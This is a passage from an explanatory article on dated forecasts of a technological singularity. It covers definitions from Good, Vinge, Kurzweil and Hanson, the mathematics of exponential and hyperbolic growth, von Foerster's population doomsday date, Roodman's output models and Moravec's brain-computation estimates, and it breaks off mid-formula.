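# Forecasts of the Technological Singularity and the Argument from General Prosperity

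## What a singularity is and what a forecast of one must say

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The usual explanation is that machines take over designing better machines, so each generation arrives sooner than the one before. People have published dates for a singularity since the 1960s, but they have used the word for several different events, so two writers who name the same year may be predicting different things.

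### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The use of the word for human history goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann*, recalled talk of ever faster technical change, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased von Neumann rather than quoting him, and the account includes no date or mechanism for the singularity.

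The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that, more probably than not, someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (remarks reproduced at organism.earth).

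Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, established the term "the Singularity". His "first in-print fling" at the idea, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage that an online dictionary of science fiction reprints in its entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, added the forecast that most later writers cite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the word to a general readership with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and put the event in 2045.

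### Four events under one name

Good's event is a self-improvement loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared it with a nuclear chain reaction because the loop runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Whether that would happen depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find after each success. In a later paper on how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in improving itself, Yudkowsky still called this an open problem.

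Vinge used the word "singularity" for a point past which people cannot predict events. He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". A person would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The definition therefore concerns what people can foresee as much as what machines can do. Vinge also insisted that superhuman intelligence must be the cause. He wrote in 1993 that fast progress without it would only bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

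Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, a definition MIT Libraries reprinted in *Year 145* (2011). Readers usually take the event to be a merger of people and machines, as in the Los Angeles Times headline *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, but in the questions and answers on the book's website, Kurzweil calls the merger "just the precursor". After it, he expects nonbiological intelligence to gain access to its own design and improve itself in ever quicker cycles, until people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. His singularity therefore includes Good's loop and a version of Vinge's limit that applies only to people who have not merged with machines.

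The economists Robin Hanson and William Nordhaus use "singularity" to mean a break in economic growth, though Vinge might well have rejected that use. World output that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. After the break, it would double in a few years or less. Economists often use "explosive growth" for rates of about 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. Statistical offices could detect the break, with some delay, in figures they already publish, without anyone having to decide whether a machine was cleverer than a person.

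Some of these meanings are incompatible. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). Their modest claims support one another: technical change feeds on itself, minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and smarter minds can build smarter minds. But their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can describe 2099 at all. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would leave the old curve once fast machines, rather than human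 brains, set its pace.

This objection does not defeat Vinge's own forecast, because he extrapolated only up to the singularity. It is a more serious problem for a promise that the world will be rich afterwards. Anyone who makes that promise must give up the strict form of Vinge's definition and hold that at least some economic facts remain predictable.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is also distinct from a singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) claimed separately that people will probably build human-level AI before 2100 and that an intelligence explosion would probably follow. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Those who accept both still disagree about the gap between the two events. Vinge expected more-than-human machines "shortly" after human-equivalent ones, whereas Kurzweil put human-level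 AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. Getting a date for a singularity from a date for AGI therefore requires an argument for the length of the gap. The distinction has mattered more since several heads of AI companies declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

Most published dates come from extending a curve, and it depends on the shape of the curve whether there is any date to find.

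Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If x is the quantity, t is time in years and g is a fixed growth rate, then dx/dt = gx. The solution is x = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value, and x doubles every (ln 2)/g years. This formula gives a finite number for every year, however distant. An exponential curve has no special point, and the position of the apparent "knee" in its graph depends on the scale of the axes.

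Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity rises. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², with k a constant. Here the growth rate is kx, so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, or

x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t).

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(kx₀), where the formula reaches infinity. Mathematicians call this date a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes 1/(2kx₀) years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 1/(kx₀) years, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. Replacing the square with any other power of x above 1 also gives a finite date, but a power of exactly 1 does not.

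An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a limit K. Its equation is dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K), and the term in brackets shrinks towards zero as x nears K.

Each of the three quantities in the table starts at 1 and doubles in the first ten years. The S-curve has a limit of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
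| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | no value | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 9.97 |

In year 15 the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 4%, which is less than the error in many historical series. Someone with only those fifteen years of data could not tell whether the quantity will pass 1,000 or never pass 10. The hyperbolic curve separates from the other two early, but it reaches infinity in year 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail by that date, because energy, materials or something else has run short. The formula does not describe what the world will look like then.

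A forecaster who expects exponential growth can still name a year, but only by choosing a threshold. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, which is 30 years if the quantity doubles every year and 60 if it doubles every two years. A threshold a thousand times higher would take about ten more doublings, so the case for a particular year depends mostly on the case for the threshold.

Writers on the singularity often blur the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In 1993 Vinge spoke of "an exponential runaway", but he described intelligent machines creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". The doubling time in that process shrinks, rather than staying constant as it does in exponential growth, and if it shrinks fast enough the growth is hyperbolic.

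### What a forecaster has to state

For a later reader to mark a forecast right or wrong, the forecaster has to state:

1. the event, which means at least saying which of the four definitions applies, or whether AGI is meant;
2. how people would recognise it, by some measurement or test that does not depend on the forecaster's own say-so;
3. the date, as a range with a probability attached, or the probability for a given date;
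4. the conditions, that is, which trends have to continue and what would cancel the forecast.

In 1993, Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In the same essay he also expected it within thirty years, so by 2023, while his abstract gave the same thirty years for "the technological means" to create it. Anyone scoring his forecast in 2024 would have had to choose between the 2023 and 2030 deadlines. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) restated the sentence with "the Singularity" as the event and stood by the schedule.

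Vinge's forecast is weakest on how to recognize a singularity. The essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. Each would need its own test, and he proposed none. He did list symptoms, including the automation of increasingly high-level work, but these would appear gradually. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he accepted that in a "soft takeoff" the transition might take years and that people might dispute when it began and ended. His range of dates is better than a single year, but he said only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside it, which could mean a chance of one in five or one in a hundred.

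Vinge stated the conditions of his forecast better than many who came after him. The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 might have been a factor of ten billion short of a brain's computing power. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up. In 2010 he added the condition that no catastrophe comes first.

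Kurzweil's forecast gives a clear date but doesn't clearly define the event. He "set the date for the Singularity" as 2045, without a range or a probability, and described it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He tied the date to the point at which the hardware produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, found it unclear why, if he meant a particular event, it would occur at that point. The number might serve as an upper bound, but the changes Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would already seem profound and disruptive.

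Kurzweil's other criterion, progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, does not help much, because progress met a version of it long ago. According to Ulam, von Neumann complained in one of his last articles that no one could have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. Unless the criterion specifies who must be unable to follow what, one reader could date the singularity to the 1950s and another could deny in 2060 that it had happened. The main condition, that information technology keeps growing exponentially at a predictable rate, is at least explicit, and people can check it long before 2045.

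Many who expect a singularity, either as Good's loop or as a break in economic growth, also expect it to bring general prosperity, meaning output per person so high that a small share of it could cover everyone's food, shelter, health care and other basic needs even if wages collapsed. The date and speed matter to that claim because they determine how long governments have to arrange a share for people without wages, and how long those people might have to live on savings before they receive it.

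## Dates taken from long-run growth in population and output

The best-known date of this kind is Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in 1960 as the day on which the human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their forecast did not involve machines, but later writers applied the same method to world output, fitting a hyperbolic curve to a long historical series and reading off the year in which the curve reaches infinity.

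### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so the authors supposed that a larger human population might grow faster than a small one. If N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants, their growth rate was

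(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k).

With k = 1 this is the square law dx/dt = kx² from the previous section. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date at which N reaches infinity. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. The day in November comes from the decimal .87, so it carries no information. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average.

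Because k is so close to 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left. The table compares the formula's results for the start of each year with population counts. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists these counts in round numbers up to 1999, and the table adds the present figure.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
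|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), growth began to fall behind the curve around 1993.

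The growth rates explain why the curve fit for so long and then failed suddenly. On the curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, or 1.7% in 1970. Real growth peaked at about 2.1% around that year. By 1994 the curve required 3% a year, and the population was growing at about half that rate. By the start of 2025 it required 53%. A hyperbola rises gently for most of its length, so a good fit along that stretch is little evidence for the doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, makes the same point by getting a reasonable fit with doomsday moved to about 2100 and k to 1.17.

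Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The worldwide average per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a "peoplo-stat", a means of cutting the birth rate to about half, with families of just over two children, but they thought it would be extraordinarily hard to set up. Birth rates fell by that much without any worldwide control. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world population remained finite.

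The forecast depended on a condition that did not hold, so it is a poor guide to whether hyperbolic growth is possible in general. It does show the risk of extrapolating a curve without asking what sustains the growth.

### More people, more ideas

Economists later supplied a reason for the curve. In 1960 Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. A million farmers can copy a better design for a plough without using it up, whereas the plough itself wears out and only one farmer can use it at a time. In 1993 Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model and fitted it to population estimates reaching back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes the model and builds on it.

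1. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land: Y = A·P^α. Here α is less than 1, because each extra worker has less land to work with.
2. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, until income falls back. Income per person therefore stays at a fixed level m, so Y = mP and P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).
3. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so technology grows at the rate gP, where g is a constant.

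According to part 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting in the growth rate from part 3 gives

dP/dt = [g/(1−α)]·P²,

which is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity. Kremer allowed the data to choose the power. He estimated that, up to 1960, the population growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Any power above zero is enough to produce a finite date.

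The model breaks down at part 2. In rich countries, higher incomes now go with fewer births, so better technology no longer produces more people to have ideas. If population levels off, technology grows only exponentially, and the model no longer gives a finite date. If ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, growth is slower than exponential. The feedback loop could resume if more output could produce more researchers without more births, which is why, as Li and colleagues observe, hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

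### Hyperbolas fitted to world output

Johansen and Sornette came to the subject from physics, where Sornette had studied how materials rupture and markets crash. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, and stock indices including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790. With a plain accelerating curve, they got singularity dates of 2078 from population, 2068 from the Dow Jones and 2067 from the S&P index.

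They considered these dates unreliable because the data swing widely around the curve, so they added a wave whose swings shorten by a constant ratio as the critical date approaches. They had found the same pattern before stock-market crashes. They fitted this formula to eight versions of the population series, leaving out a few points at one end or the other, and got 2052, give or take ten years. A more elaborate formula for the Dow Jones gave 2053.

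The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding the wave reduces the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the population series has few points. A second solution for the same population data gives 2079. The result from the version of the series ending in 1970 disagreed with those from the other seven, so an analyst working in 1970 could not have obtained the same result. For the Dow Jones, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits because the parameters fell outside ranges taken largely from earlier crashes. Their preferred fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

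Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did the most careful work of this kind. He built a series for gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roughly, his model says that

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is output, s measures investment, δ covers depreciation and B measures how strongly the size of the economy speeds up its growth. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated history's departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that follows, so the same laws could have produced many different histories.

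He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the main growth term by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. When he included estimates back to a million BCE, the median moved to 2041 with one observation per decade after 1950, or 2060 with one per year. The same method applied to population alone gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, because the fall in birth rates has a larger effect on that estimate.

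In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This probability and the standard error of 8 years are valid only if the equation is right and the economy keeps following it. Von Foerster's forecast failed because growth stopped following his equation.

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman tested how much errors in the estimates would change the forecast. He assumed that all the estimates were wrong in the same direction, by a factor of about 2.7 for the oldest and by almost nothing for recent ones. Lowering the estimates moved the median date to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. Errors of that size matter little because they are small compared with the rise in output from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion, a factor of about 46,000.

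The test does not address the fact that, for most of history, the output figures are population figures multiplied by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. For dates before 1500 where he lacked an estimate, he assumed that income had risen along with population. Researchers have also copied and adjusted one another's population figures for decades, so agreement among their series is not independent confirmation. The ancient data show that population growth sped up over the millennia, but they are much weaker evidence about output separately from population. This matters now that output no longer tracks population.

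### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, divides the same history into periods of exponential growth. In his account, each period lasts a very long time, and then the economy shifts fairly quickly to a new exponential with a much shorter doubling time. His curve never reaches infinity, so he forecasts the next shift.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times) used De Long's estimates of world output, replacing the oldest with newer ones, for a total of 54 data points over two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Three exponentials, joined by a formula that allows sharp or gradual transitions, had an average error of 1.7%. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison. The speed-ups in the table follow from his doubling times.

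| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

World output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. The fitted doubling time is shorter because the curve places the world partway through a slow industrial transition, in which the industrial mode overtakes the older one only in 2020.

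To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of those in the table. Dividing 6.3 years by each gave him doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the choice of formula. He had also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%, and under that model the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000 he was writing that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

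Hanson's later article for engineers, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the version people usually quote. In its rounder numbers, the hunting economy doubled every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. From these increases Hanson inferred that the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

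The arithmetic does not quite work. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. A range of a week to a month requires a starting point of about six years, as in the earlier model. Even three months would be far beyond the usual threshold for explosive growth, but the error shows how much the headline number depends on whether one starts from observed growth or from the future growth the model predicts.

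Hanson estimated the timing by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. He found nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so by that measure the next transition was already overdue in 2008. Brains doubled 16 times, and an industrial era with as many doublings would end around 2075. No theory supports the assumption that eras contain similar numbers of doublings, and Hanson offered it only as a possibility. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published in the same month as his first announcement, uses a separate argument from trends in saving and investment to place very fast growth around 2150.

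The inference rests on two economic transitions, or three if the growth of brains is counted, though that was not economic growth. Two cases are enough to show that the growth rate can jump a hundredfold, but too few to predict how large the next jump would be or whether there will be one. Hanson did propose a cause, machines cheap and capable enough to replace human labour across most of the economy, which makes the forecast more believable. But the date then depends on when such machines arrive, which cannot be estimated from the history of farming.

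### Milestones and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, used events instead of quantities. He assembled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, beginning with the Big Bang and the formation of galaxies and ending in the late twentieth century. He returned to this exercise some twenty years later in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024). He had originally assumed that all 28 were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by another after ten years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by another after a hundred years.

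Kurzweil used these milestones in four charts in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change keeps accelerating. Modis found that an exponential and an S-curve fitted the milestones about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshot. The two curves give completely different forecasts.

| Next milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
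| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis's exponential curve plots complexity against the number of the milestone. Plotted against time, it is a hyperbola. If complexity roughly doubles with each milestone, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit in before about 2022. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, fitted a hyperbola to Kurzweil's milestones directly and got 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Both equations closely resemble von Foerster's.

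By Modis's count, none of the five milestones that the exponential predicted for 2009 to 2021 arrived. He concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and would now decline. The evidence against the exponential is fairly good, since hardly anyone would claim that five changes on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy occurred in those twelve years. The case for the S-curve is much weaker, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who counts the AI systems released since late 2022 as the 29th milestone would date it about thirteen years later than the exponential does and about a decade earlier than the S-curve does.

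People know more about recent events and consider more of them important, so the milestones on any such list would cluster near the present even if change had been steady. Evidence of accelerating population growth does not have this problem, because counting people does not require judging which events were important.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The most damaging evidence against the hyperbolic forecasts comes from recent decades, which are also the best measured. The growth rate of world population has roughly halved since its peak around 1970. World output kept growing, but Roodman's tests show that since 1960 it has grown more slowly than his model predicted. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with his value of B that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that output was growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is under 4% a year.

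The slowdown also makes the predicted date later. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031, which was 31 years away. With data to 2019, the median was 2047, still 28 years away. De Long's figures, also stopped in 2000, gave 2022.

Johansen and Sornette had already argued that real systems never reach infinity, because friction and finite size round off the peak. A coin spinning on a table, for example, rattles faster and faster and then stops. On this view, the slowdown in population growth is a sign that the transition has begun, and eighty years is a small part of a two-thousand-year series. This could be true, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth would count as evidence for it.

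Roodman's better reply is that economists have no simple explanation for steady growth either. The standard models produce it because economists assume that one of the inputs, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. When every input depends on output, the modeled economy tends to speed up or collapse. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and it is not obvious why that rate held steady while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. These two centuries of steady growth might be a pause in a much longer acceleration.

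They might also be the normal state of an industrial economy. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rose by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth rate tends to fall. Philippon (2023) had found in *Additive Growth* that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A history of long steady stretches with rare jumps looks more like Hanson's staircase than a hyperbola, although these jumps are far smaller than the ones he expects.

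Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable, in either direction, than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. In one of his simulations, accelerating growth used up natural resources and output fell to zero. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. But neither his data series nor the others measure progress in AI, so anyone who expects AI to restart the old feedback loop needs a separate estimate of when machines could do what additional people used to do.

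## Dates taken from trends in computing power

One way to estimate when machines could do the work of additional people is to compare computers with brains. The price of computing has a record going back more than a century. If a brain has a fixed capacity, a forecaster can extend that record until an affordable computer matches it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil all used a version of this argument, which has three premises:

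1. A human brain does work equal to a certain number of computer operations per second.
2. Affordable computers will reach that number in a particular year.
3. Machines as intelligent as people will follow once they do.

The record of computer prices supports only the claim about affordable computers. The estimate of the brain's computing power rests on anatomy and much guesswork. Most critics object to the inference from powerful hardware to intelligence.

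### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the conversion:

- The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
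- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

That comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what efficient programs would need to reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

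Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so he could have explained a machine ten times stronger or weaker in the same way.

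The estimate also rose over time. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began in the 1970s with 10¹², based on a count of switching operations. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

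In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The supercomputer came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. No human-level machine followed, but this was a poor test of the third premise, because hardly anyone used such machines for AI. Moravec had expected this, since using a supercomputer to imitate one person would cost more than employing one of the millions of people available.

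His later hardware forecast was also fairly accurate. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. From this he predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second, though only on work that can be split into many parallel parts.

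In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) forecast human-level machines for 2040 and machines that surpass people for 2050. In his article *Rise of the Robots*, published the same year, he wrote that a typical personal computer had to become at least a million times more powerful, which would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take only 20 years at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s. The 2040 date better fits the slower pace of earlier decades.

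### From computing power to intelligence

Moravec supported the third premise with the history of AI research. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the United States. He concluded that the field had lacked computing power more than ideas. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

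Events since then mostly support Moravec. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, existed in the 1980s but became far more capable once researchers could train large ones on a lot of data. This progress also required new designs, so more computing power alone was not enough.

Moravec also wrote that if his assumption was wrong, people would find particular skills that robots could not master even after their computers had enough power. His own forecasts contain such a case. He expected that by 2010 a robot the size of a person, with computing power comparable to a lizard's (5 × 10⁹ instructions per second), would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived on time, but the general-purpose robots did not, even though ordinary computers passed 5 × 10⁹ instructions per second before 2010. Either the conversion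 from the retina gives too low a figure for such work, or something other than computing power held robots back.

Vinge did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, but in 1993 he reported that most participants in a workshop the year before had accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that is 2002 to 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030. He also expected the software to be so difficult to write that machines would not become self-aware until their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain late in Moravec's range, Vinge's range would leave little time for it to improve that much.

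A decade later he took the problem more seriously. In notes from 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still considered the range reasonable but named software complexity as the strongest argument against a singularity. He proposed a half-joking law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware doubled every year, software would then improve by the same amount each year instead of accelerating.

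### Kurzweil's 2029 and how far an error would move it

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which was higher than Moravec's estimate. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, while the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gave 2023. Per $1,000, the RTX 4090 provides about 1/200 of that speed on ordinary arithmetic. The shortfall is smaller on the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use.

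In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil acknowledged that the software was more controversial than the hardware. He proposed copying the brain's methods. He expected scanners to improve exponentially and microscopic robots to map the brain from inside in the 2020s, giving researchers a working model of human intelligence by the middle of that decade. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

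According to Fortune, Kurzweil tells audiences that doubling every year multiplies computing power by 1,000 in ten years. The same arithmetic shows how much a forecast shifts if it underestimates the brain's computing power. If the brain does 1,000 times as much work as a forecaster assumed, computers need about ten more doublings to match it (2ⁿ = 1,000, so n = log 1,000 / log 2 ≈ 10). The predicted date is then ten years later if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and twenty years later if it doubles every two years. The table also includes larger errors and the delays Kurzweil gave when a critic raised the question in 2000.

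| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if power doubles every year | Delay if power doubles every two years | Kurzweil's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 years | 20 years | 9 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 40 years | 17 years |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 60 years | 26 years |

Kurzweil concluded that even a large error in estimating the computing power required would not change the date much. Exponential growth does make up for bad estimates quickly, but his figures assume that each doubling takes less than a year. Large errors are also quite possible. He thought that copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his figure for general human intelligence, so the requirement depends heavily on how much of the brain's detail matters.

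### The law of accelerating returns and 2045

Kurzweil justified extending the trend with what he called the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in an essay of that name (Kurzweil 2001). People use each generation of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the last ones. Success also attracts money, which pays for more research. Kurzweil's *Scientific American* article "Merging of Mind and Machine" reports that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

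A shrinking doubling time sounds like the hyperbolic growth in von Foerster's population formula. But Kurzweil described "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially with time. If x is computing power per dollar and g and h are constants, then dx/dt = g·e^(ht)·x, and the solution is

x = x₀ · exp[(g/h)(e^(ht) − 1)].

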